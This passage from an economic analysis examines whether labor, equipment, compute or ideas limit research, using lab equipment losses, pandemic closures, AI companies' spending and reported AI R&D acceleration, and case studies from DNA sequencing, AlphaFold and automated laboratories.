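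Some scientists recovered by changing direction. Among those who lost specialized equipment, output fell by about 33 percent in newer laboratories but by only 16 percent in older ones, where the lab heads shifted more toward new topics. Presumably their old materials were tied to questions with less left to discover. This resembles the choice between projects A and B in the theory of budgets, where a laboratory copes with a shortage by picking work that needs less of what it lacks.

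The measured effect of losing generic equipment, such as incubators and sequencing machines, depends heavily on when researchers measure it. In the first two years, heads who had lost only generic equipment did worse than those who had lost specialized equipment. Then insurers, universities or relief funds paid for replacements, and output returned to roughly the level of the matched scientists. The loss limited research until the equipment was replaced, but someone who looked only at the fifth year might conclude that such equipment doesn't limit research.

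The 63 percent increase in the oldest laboratories is the most surprising result and the least certain, because it comes from a small subgroup. Some of these laboratories' heads also moved into better buildings, and heads of older laboratories differ from heads of newer ones in seniority and connections. If the result is even partly right, up-to-date equipment raised output without a matching increase in staff. These laboratories must then have been working with equipment well below the best level, perhaps because insurance was their only source of a large sum for equipment.

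A shortage of materials can have similar effects without damaging the scientist's own laboratory. In *Fire and Mice*, Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler (2020) studied a 1989 fire that killed about 400,000 animals at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest breeder of laboratory mice. They found that the effect was especially strong for scientists who had no substitute for the strains they needed, and that affected scientists published more on topics new to them. Whether an input limits research therefore depends partly on what else is available.

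### A cheaper motion sensor

Sudden gains are rarer than sudden losses. One came in November 2010, when Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 game controller that tracked players' movements in three dimensions. Cameras that researchers had used for similar work cost $10,000 to $20,000. Within a week, a student in Spain had written software that let other devices use the Kinect's data, and engineers began to use the Kinect for research.

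*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) compared researchers in motion sensing with similar researchers in other parts of computer science and electrical engineering, from four years before the launch to four years after. Those who had already worked on motion sensing published 9 percent more papers than the comparison group after the launch. Researchers who entered the area after the launch published 65 percent more, or 36 percent more excluding their motion-sensing papers.

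The 9 percent figure is more trustworthy because it covers researchers who were already in the field before the Kinect existed. Researchers counted as newcomers only after publishing on motion sensing, so that group leaves out anyone who bought a Kinect but never published on the subject. People who were about to become more productive may also have been more likely to try a new area.

Even the 9 percent does not show whether equipment or programmers' time was scarce, because the Kinect could have relieved either shortage. It made recording movement cheaper, and it also did much of the image processing for which researchers had previously written their own code. Furman and Teodoridis believe that saving this skilled labor mattered more than the lower price.

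The size of the gain is also unremarkable for an input that makes up little of a laboratory's budget. With a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is 1, an input that accounts for only 2 percent of spending raises output by about 9 percent if it becomes a hundred times cheaper. Furman and Teodoridis thought that cameras cost little compared with running a motion-sensing laboratory.

### Closed laboratories in 2020

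The COVID-19 pandemic cut off access to laboratories on a much larger scale. *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, by Myers, Tham and colleagues, reports an April 2020 survey of 4,535 faculty members and principal investigators in the United States and Europe. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54, and their research time by 24 percent. Research time fell by 30 to 40 percent in biology, chemistry and other fields that rely on laboratories, and least in fields that need less equipment, such as mathematics and economics.

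The survey is weaker evidence that equipment was limiting than it first appears, because it measured hours of research and not results. Hours are a measure of labor, and a biochemist without a bench cannot put in a normal week of research, so the closures seem to have reduced labor and access to equipment at the same time. Home life also changed during the closures. Scientists with a child aged five or younger lost 17 percent more research time than others, all else being equal.

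Myers and colleagues also found that facility closures played "virtually no role" once they held other factors constant. This may still be compatible with the large losses of time in laboratory fields. Their method kept only the variables that best predicted lost time, and a scientist's field partly predicts whether their building closed, so the method could have kept field and dropped closure. The low response rate is another problem. Only 1.6 percent of the scientists who received the survey answered it, and those with notable experiences to report were probably more likely to do so.

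By the time of a second survey, in January 2021, scientists were working an average of only 2.2 hours a week less than normal (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021, *Loss of New Ideas*). But those who did not work on COVID-19 had started 36 percent fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019, while their publications had fallen by only 9 percent. Scientists can write up old data when they can't collect more, so a count of papers in 2020 would have missed most of the decline in new projects.

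Gao and colleagues found that the decline in new projects was about the same in nearly every field. If access to equipment had been the main limit, laboratory fields should have lost far more projects than mathematics did. They suggest causes shared by all fields, including stress and the lack of face-to-face meetings, and they also found fewer new collaborations on research unrelated to COVID-19. Their evidence is correlational, but it suggests that research can run short of new ideas and partners even when researchers have enough time and equipment.

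### A two-by-two experiment for laboratories

Most of these studies observe losses, and gains may not have the opposite effect. If a laboratory needs two inputs in fixed proportions and has exactly matching supplies of them, it loses output when either shrinks but gains nothing when only one grows. Evidence from losses can therefore count against single limitation, but it can't easily distinguish independent from simultaneous co-limitation. The evidence from renewed equipment in old laboratories supports independent co-limitation, though only for equipment and in a small group.

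Laboratories that lost both people and equipment could help show how the two shortages combine. In the laboratory with fixed proportions, losing 10 percent of both inputs reduces output no more than losing 10 percent of one, because the remaining people and equipment still match. With a smooth CES function (ρ = −0.4 and equal weights), losing both reduces output nearly twice as much as losing one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare laboratories that lost people, equipment, both or neither. Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out that they cannot compare people with equipment because they studied shocks only to equipment. Waldinger studied shocks to both, but the main estimates give the effect of each separately.

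An experiment could create all four groups deliberately, as ecologists do with nitrogen and phosphorus, and as the proposed survey of AI managers would do hypothetically. A funder would choose laboratories at random to receive more research labor, more experimental capacity, both or neither. If the increase is 20 percent and output rises in proportion when both inputs do, the possible results are:

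| What limits the laboratories | More labor | More experiments | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor only | +20% | 0 | +20% |
| Experiments only | 0 | +20% | +20% |
| Both, simultaneously | 0 | 0 | +20% |
| Labor first, then experiments (5% spare capacity) | +5% | 0 | +20% |
| Both, independently (smooth, ρ = −0.4) | +9% | +9% | +20% |
| Labor in half of the laboratories, experiments in the other half | +10% | +10% | +20% |

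The experiment would have to be large if it counted papers. The laboratory heads in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's sample published an average of 3.8 papers a year, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent increase over the group that received nothing, the funder would need about 1,250 laboratories in each group. Adjusting for earlier output would reduce this to about 400 if earlier output predicted two-thirds of the variation between laboratories. Doubling the inputs instead of adding 20 percent would reduce it to about 75 even without that adjustment, because the expected effect would be 38 percent. But the experiment would then measure the effect of a large change, which can run into shortages that did not matter at the start.

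Laboratories would also have to keep the other input fixed. A laboratory that received two extra researchers might spend its next grant on instruments, so the experiment would measure the value of money in general. The funder could reduce this problem by lending technicians and reserving time on shared instruments. It should count completed experiments and new projects as well as papers, because the pandemic surveys show how slowly the number of papers responds.

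The last two rows of the table are almost identical, which is a problem for every study in this section. If half of all laboratories lack people and the other half lack equipment, average output falls after a loss of either, even though no laboratory has two limits at once. To distinguish this mixed group from laboratories with smooth independent limits, the funder would have to move the same laboratories through all four conditions in random order. Each laboratory with smooth independent limits would gain from more labor in one period and from more experiments in another, while each laboratory in the mixed group would gain from only one of them. This design works best for short projects, since a technician's code or a new set of samples can keep raising output after the technician has left.

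## Evidence from AI companies

AI companies have accidentally run something like one arm of that experiment. Since 2025, AI systems have made coding much cheaper for them, while the chips that run experiments have stayed expensive. The results are harder to interpret than those of a planned experiment, because nobody assigned the cheaper coding at random and the companies were buying more chips throughout. But the results concern the case Greenblatt and Davidson were arguing about.

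### What companies spend on people and experiments

OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to The Information, a technology news site. If a company budgets sensibly, its output elasticities are proportional to its spending. With constant returns, labor would then have an elasticity of 0.41 and experiments 0.59, which is not far from the even weights Davidson assumed.

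These numbers depend heavily on what counts as an experiment. OpenAI reportedly spent another $3 billion on compute for training. But Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of the company's R&D compute that year went to final training runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. If that share holds for the full $4 billion, experiments cost $3.6 billion. The salary figure is uncertain too, because it may leave out stock, a large part of pay at AI companies, and may include people who do no research.

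| How to count | Labor | Experiments | Elasticity of labor | Elasticity of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported salaries and research compute | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Reported salaries and 90% of all R&D compute | $0.7 billion | $3.6 billion | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| The same, if stock doubles the cost of staff | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| The same, without stock, if half of salaries go to people who do no research | $0.35 billion | $3.6 billion | 0.09 | 0.91 |

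With ρ = −0.4, unlimited labor would multiply the pace of research by at most 3.8 in the first row and 1.3 in the last, so the choice of accounting categories could greatly change the estimate. Spending is also a poor guide to value when companies pay unusual prices. Some get compute through partnerships with cloud providers that invest in them, and some may be buying chips now for use later.

How companies divide their compute is more informative than these totals, because the chips used for research have other uses. If labor were the only limit on research, extra experiments would be worth nothing, and OpenAI could have moved much of that 90 percent to final training runs or serving paying customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. It is unlikely that all these developers were wasting most of their research compute,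 so labor was probably not the only limit.

More recent figures cover growth but not spending. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If each company's compute grew at the same rate as the world's, compute per employee rose by only 10 to 65 percent a year. Greenblatt estimated that the ratio of compute to labor had at least doubled every year since 2012. Compute and staff have lately grown at much closer rates than before, as we would expect of companies that keep them in balance.

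### What researchers expected from abundant labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what abundant labor would do. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI wrote much of researchers' code. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy could think 30 times as fast as a human, which makes 900 times as much labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

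The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and they stressed how unsure they were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments.

The CES function can convert these guesses into values of σ. With equal weights, 900 times as much labor doubles the pace of research if σ is 0.5, makes it 4.8 times as fast if σ is 0.71, and makes it 30 times as fast if σ is 1. The researchers' range therefore corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. Their guesses are incompatible with both easy substitution and fixed proportions between matched inputs, where labor alone would achieve nothing. However, the range is too wide to help choose among the values economists argue about. If the copies duplicated each other's work, the effective increase in labor would be smaller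 than 900-fold and the implied σ would be higher.

The researchers' comments about the size of experiments are more useful than their overall guesses. Small experiments need little compute, and coding time usually limits how many a team can run. Large experiments are limited mainly by compute, and teams fix most bugs at small scale before starting one. A company that runs both kinds is therefore limited by staff time in some of its work and by compute in the rest, much like the laboratory that chose between projects A and B.

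How much extra labor could help would then depend on whether small experiments can replace large ones. One researcher warned that some methods work only at large scale. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. The same worry led Davidson to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Another researcher said talent was scarcer than chips for work that needs little compute at any scale, such as writing better prompts and fine-tuning specialized models.

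Forethought interviewed only five people, whom it found through its interviewers' professional networks. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. At the time, none of them had seen AI do most of a company's coding, which has since happened.

### What happened when code became cheap

AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Engineers and AI agents finished one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

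*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

Amdahl's law shows why both findings can be true. If writing code takes 20 percent of a project's time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.8 + 0.05), or about 1.18. An 18 percent gain would be hard to detect in something as uneven as AI progress. Google's finding is good evidence against a large speed-up, but it does not rule out a modest one.

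In an interview in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive's general remark is weaker evidence than the safety report, but AI may also have become more useful since that report.

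Anthropic saw a larger change in coding. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued that the increase still implied a large gain. Kwa reasoned that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

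Part of the argument is that eightfold growth in code means engineers now do much less other work per line. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work. If each line still needed as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. One reader of Kwa objected that teams may be testing many more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, coding is no longer a limit, but good ideas are as scarce as before.

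OpenAI increased the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding a hundredfold, which is more informative than the amount of code. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose it rose from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, and the added compute was taken from experiments. If the elasticity of research speed is 0.6 for experiments and 0.4 for labor, the loss of experiments would slow research by about 6 percent. OpenAI would then need about 17 percent more effective labor to make up for this.

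If experiments were the only limit, no amount of extra labor would make up for running fewer of them. OpenAI's managers evidently thought extra labor was still worth the chips it used, though some of the coding may have been for products, and some may have replaced work that employees used to do.

### Labor or compute at Anthropic?

The most detailed outside study of one company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent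 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. It covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

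Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that Anthropic could be less than a year from fully automated self-improvement. But training compute is only part of a company's compute. Compute for experiments could have limited research throughout, while Anthropic kept buying or reassigning enough chips to relieve the shortage.

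Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, made this objection precise with a formula that Greenblatt had used:

progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes each researcher more productive, each unit of research compute also becomes more valuable, because there are more good ideas to test. As long as the price of extra compute stays the same, the company should increase compute in proportion to effective labor. Labor then accounts for 55 percent of the resulting gain and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by 0.55 gives AI a 44 percent share.

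Some of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. For the question of which inputs bind, we need to know how much faster research would have gone if compute had stayed on its old path. METR's figures imply that the part of the acceleration linked to AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That number fits three quite different histories:

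| How labor and research compute combine | Extra compute that Anthropic added because of AI | Increase in effective labor | Speed-up from AI with no extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's formula | None | 2.5 times | 1.7 |
| Tadepalli's formula | In proportion to labor | 1.7 times | 1.3 |
| Fixed proportions, evenly matched | In proportion to labor | 1.7 times | 1.0 |

In the last row, AI labor alone has no effect, yet Anthropic still speeds up as much as in the first row. We therefore can't tell from METR's headline figure whether the two limits were independent or simultaneous. Monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute would help a lot to settle this.

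Tadepalli did not have figures for the growth in compute and inferred it from what a sensible company would do. The inference fails if extra chips were expensive or slow to arrive. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, relays Tadepalli's answers to this objection. For AI to deserve 80 percent of the credit, Tadepalli argues, either the cost of additional compute must rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute, or Anthropic must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would also be "shocked" if frontier companies did not constantly attend to how they allocate compute. That is plausible for chips a company already owns, but a shortage could sharply raise the cost of new ones.

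Barlark also repeats quotes from Anthropic staff. One researcher says they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another credits AI with letting people try many more experiments at once. If these remarks are typical, the added labor from AI raised output for a while, and then shortages of ideas and compute became more important.

### Whether better judgment saves experiments

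A shortage of ideas matters because a good idea can replace many experiments. Suppose one experiment in ten leads to an improvement. If a researcher with better taste (skill in choosing which experiments are worth running) raises that to one in five, the company will get twice as many improvements from the same chips, as many as it would get by doubling its research compute.

The researchers whom Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that many people already choose very well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, so a company with abundant labor might find more of the valuable ones. Even without being brilliant, AI staff could bring some gains by watching every experiment constantly and stopping failing ones early, or by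 not running experiments that answer confused questions.

AI systems have improved at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time. Claude models from 2025 did so 50 percent of the time. The comparison doesn't measure how many experiments the better decisions saved. A model that beats human researchers on 64 percent of small choices might save very little compute if the choices that use the most compute are the hard ones.

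AI has done worse on harder tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI models' best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

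AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but fell short on the research itself.

In both tests, the agents could write code and run experiments, so they probably lacked judgment. One technique and two papers are too small a sample to show how AI performs across the field, and the agents might have achieved more with a larger budget. But the tests suggest that research labor is made up of different inputs. If coding and judgment are complements, an eightfold increase in code may raise effective labor only slightly.

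That could also explain why Google showed no significant speed-up. Google may have had plenty of code and enough compute but too little human attention to direct the work. An outsider would see the same flat trend whether the shortage was of chips or of people with good ideas, but a company would need to respond to the two shortages in opposite ways.

### Asking research managers

Managers at AI companies may know which shortage they face. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and compute would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead of human labor. Their proposed survey about doubling researchers, compute or both would be even cheaper.

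Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times as much progress with twice the researchers, 1.4 times with twice the compute and 1.9 times with both. Each input then limits research independently, because doubling either one alone increases progress. The base-2 logarithms of the first two answers give the average elasticities over the doubling, about 0.38 for researchers and 0.49 for compute. If the manager had answered 1, 1 and 1.9, the limits would be simultaneous, because only doubling both inputs would increase progress.

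The answers would reveal much less about substitution. With a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is 1, the first two answers multiplied together equal the third. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, doubling either input gives 1.38, and 1.38 × 1.38 is 1.91 instead of 2. No manager can estimate progress that precisely. A question about ten times as many researchers would separate the possibilities better:

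| Research labor, with compute fixed | σ = 0, evenly matched | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.0 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Ten times as much | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

But few managers have had their staff grow tenfold without also getting more compute, so their answers to that question would be closer to forecasts than to reports of experience.

Answers to even the simpler survey questions may be unreliable. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey about AI use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Self-reported gains from AI vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times among Anthropic's staff, and they consider the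 Anthropic figure very likely an overestimate.

Managers who hope for a larger budget also have a reason to exaggerate what they could do with it. It would help to ask for examples along with numbers, such as the last experiment that waited for chips and the last results that waited for someone to analyze them. The survey should also ask separately about engineers and about people who choose research directions, since AI has so far made only the engineers' work much faster.

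### Which kind of limitation fits

The companies' choices suggest that more than one input limits their research. They devoted most of their R&D compute to experiments, which would be wasteful if only labor were scarce. OpenAI then moved research compute toward coding, which would not help if experiments were the only bottleneck. But these choices, like Davidson's evidence from salaries, are consistent with both independent and simultaneous co-limitation.

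If compute per employee rose by 10 to 65 percent a year, it was 1.2 to 2.7 times as high after two years. Anthropic's code per engineer rose eightfold over about the same period, so its code per unit of compute rose roughly three- to sevenfold. That would be hard to explain if every experiment needed a fixed amount of code. It suggests that extra labor was still useful without a matching increase in compute, as independent co-limitation implies. This evidence is rough because the chip figures cover the whole world and much of Anthropic's code has nothing to do with experiments.

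Independent co-limitation therefore fits the evidence best, and the elasticity of output is probably falling for coding and rising for compute and judgment. Some of the co-limitation may arise because chips limit large experiments while code limits small ones. This mixture of projects still counts as co-limitation, unlike a mixture of separate laboratories, because managers can move people and chips between projects, and more of either would raise the company's total output.

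The recent acceleration may instead have come from better training methods, without much change in the supply of labor or experiments. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities that began when companies introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and spent more compute on running models. Progress did not accelerate on one of its four measures, where models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. If a new training method produced most of the gain, the benchmarks are weak evidence about whether people or chips were holding research back.

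## Case studies from biology, chemistry and drug discovery

An AI company can move chips between kinds of work in days, but a biologist can't use a sequencing machine in place of a mouse colony. So when one step of laboratory research becomes much cheaper, the steps around it may stay slow for years. Several steps have become far cheaper since 1980, so we can see what held research back next.

### DNA sequencing

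In 2001, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million at centers funded by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). By 2022 it cost about $500, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures. The cost fell 190,000-fold, and the steepest fall began in 2008, when the centers switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) puts the cost at $340,000 in 2008 and $4,200 in 2015. Manufacturers quote lower prices. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) gives $1,000 for 2015 and about $200 for 2025, and in October Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome.

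Two sequencing prices for 2015 differ by a factor of four, probably because they cover different things. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the institute counts labor, reagents, machines and initial data processing, but not quality control, the search for variants or their interpretation. Its well-known cost curve therefore describes one step of the work. Muir and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether quoted prices include sample preparation.

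The effect on the other steps depends on the job. *Upscaling biodiversity monitoring* reports the cost of using DNA to identify insects caught in traps across Germany. *Microcosting Study of Genomic Profiling for Precision Cancer Medicine* covers tumor tests in Norway. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of whole tumor genomes in German hospitals.

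| Work | Cost per sample | Staff | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect survey | €46 | 74% | 26%, including 11% for sequencing |
| Tumor profiling, Norway | $2,944 | 35% | 34% |
| Whole tumor genomes, Germany, 300 patients a year | €5,273 | 14% | 47% |
| Whole tumor genomes, Germany, 2,000 patients a year | €3,455 | 9% | 71% |

Labor was the main limit on the insect survey. Staff spent about 800 of 1,030 working hours sorting insects by size and grinding them up. Even if sequencing had been free, the survey would have cost only about a tenth less.

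In the German hospitals, sequencing is still the largest expense, partly because cancer doctors want so much of it. The flow cell alone, the slide on which the machine reads the DNA, costs €2,060 per patient. Altbürger and colleagues assume that the machine reads the tumor's DNA 100 times and the patient's healthy DNA 30 times, more than four times as much sequencing as for an ordinary genome. Reading the tumor 500 times would reveal rarer mutations but more than double the total cost. Cheaper sequencing has made larger experiments worthwhile, as cheaper chips did in AI research, so sequencing's share of the budget hasn't collapsed.

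Project size can also affect which step is the bottleneck, so two laboratories in the same field can have different bottlenecks even when they pay the same prices. According to *Establishing single cell RNA transcriptomics*, sample preparation makes up much of the budget of a small project that sequences the RNA of single cells, while sequencing tends to be the largest expense in a large one.

Interpreting a patient's genome is now the bottleneck in diagnosing rare diseases. Each person carries about 75,000 rare variants that a clinician might have to consider, according to *Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods for rare disease diagnosis*. *Making sense of missense* cites a finding that highly trained experts needed an average of 7.3 hours to analyze one case. At $60 an hour, that is about $440, more than twice Illumina's price for sequencing the genome. *AI in variant analysis*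 calls this work the rate-limiting step in genetic testing.

More experts would shorten the wait, but they could not diagnose everyone. *Genomic Strategies in Pediatric Care* reports that about 40 to 60 percent of patients with a suspected single-gene disorder still have no molecular diagnosis. Some carry variants that standard machines detect poorly. Others have variants in genes that nobody yet knows cause disease, and finding out takes more patients and experiments on cells or animals. Diagnosis is therefore short of both labor and experiments, even though one kind of experiment has become 190,000 times cheaper, because throughput can rise for one kind of experiment without rising for the others.

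Computing mostly didn't become another bottleneck, even though the volume of data grew so fast, because programmers found better methods. Muir and colleagues show that the time needed to match DNA fragments to a reference genome fell roughly in line with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. In the Norwegian tumor tests, software and data storage account for 1 percent of the cost. Nobody has found an equally good shortcut for deciding whether a rare variant makes a child ill. The bottleneck took roughly 10 to 15 years after the price drop of 2008 to shift from reading DNA to interpreting it.

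### Protein structures

Cheap sequencing also revealed the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but a protein's function depends on its three-dimensional shape, which biologists had to determine by experiment. Determining one structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). After five decades, biologists had determined about 130,000 distinct structures.

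AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, partly by comparing related sequences from many species. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million by July 2022.

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold's release, biologists kept adding experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, at almost the same rate through early 2024. This suggests that predictions did not replace experiments. More than 60 percent of the structures near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so biologists were not just finishing old projects. Biologists as a whole also did not move far toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly.

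After AlphaFold, biologists changed how they worked out protein structures. In the most common method, a biologist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and works out which structure would scatter them in the observed pattern. The last step is much easier with a similar structure as a template. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the X-ray structures with no known relative relied on a template. Afterward the share rose by 21 percentage points, and AlphaFold often supplied the template.

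It is less clear why an easier last step did not raise the total. Growing crystals and getting time at an X-ray facility may still limit the rate. Hill and Stein also suggest that experts may keep doing the work they are trained for after it stops being useful. But experiments can still fill gaps in the predictions. About a tenth of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence are in the wrong position, and it usually predicts a protein's default shape rather than the one it takes when a drug binds to it. It would be useful to check whether biologists now need less than the usual 11 months between collecting their data and submitting a structure.

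Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, seem to contradict the flat total. They found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures. If a fifth of structural biologists had adopted AlphaFold and it had raised each one's submissions by 47 percent, the total would have risen by about 9 percent, but Hill and Stein saw a slight rise at most. Either fewer biologists adopted it, or much of the difference reflects the kind of researcher who did. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but they describe the result as an association. Adopters also published only 2.5 percent more papers.

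The effect on later research is easier to see. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one and so gained little. Papers on the newly predicted proteins increased by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. Neither result shows that total research grew, because scientists may have switched between proteins.

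Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, offer a model to compare this with. They treat scientific productivity as the product of productivity in four stages:

productivity = questions × ideas × experimental designs × testing.

If research output is the product of several factors, as in Kremer's O-ring model, doubling any one of them doubles output. AlphaFold, cited as the main proof that AI can help with the design stage, had a much smaller effect, of 25 percent. By Amdahl's law, if making a step instant raises output by 25 percent, that step took a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough, because part of the 25 percent reflects researchers shifting their attention between proteins, but it suggests that AlphaFold removed one delay among several.

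Hill and Stein found no visible effect on early drug research. Over three years, published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein did not shift toward the newly predicted proteins. Their estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that scientists first need to learn what a protein does and how it contributes to a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the promising targets, because as many as 4,500 human proteins might respond to drugs and approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them.

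### Automated laboratories

In principle, robots could relieve a shortage of experiments. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. Software proposes a recipe based on published ones, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and other software analyzes X-ray data to determine what was made. In 2023 its team reported that the lab had tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of 58 target compounds, which the team described as new. People chose the targets with the help of computer predictions.

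Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, went through the X-ray data themselves and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, whereas in the predicted structures each element had its own positions. The Berkeley team accepted that people could analyze the data better than its software, but maintained that the laboratory had made most of its target compounds.

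Specialists argued for months over the results of 17 days of robot work. The weak step was recognizing what the furnaces had made, so more furnaces would not have helped. If a specialist needs half a day to check one product properly, a laboratory that makes 21 a day needs more than ten specialists. In that case the laboratory still needs labor after automating, and may well need more of it.

A project from early 2026 avoided this problem because a machine could measure its product reliably. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated laboratories, had the language model GPT-5 design mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the best one cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent. People still handled reagents and improved the protocols. The protein glows, so a sensor could measure how much of it each mixture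 produced, and the model and the robots could both work at full speed. The main doubt is whether mixtures tuned for one glowing protein work as well for other proteins.

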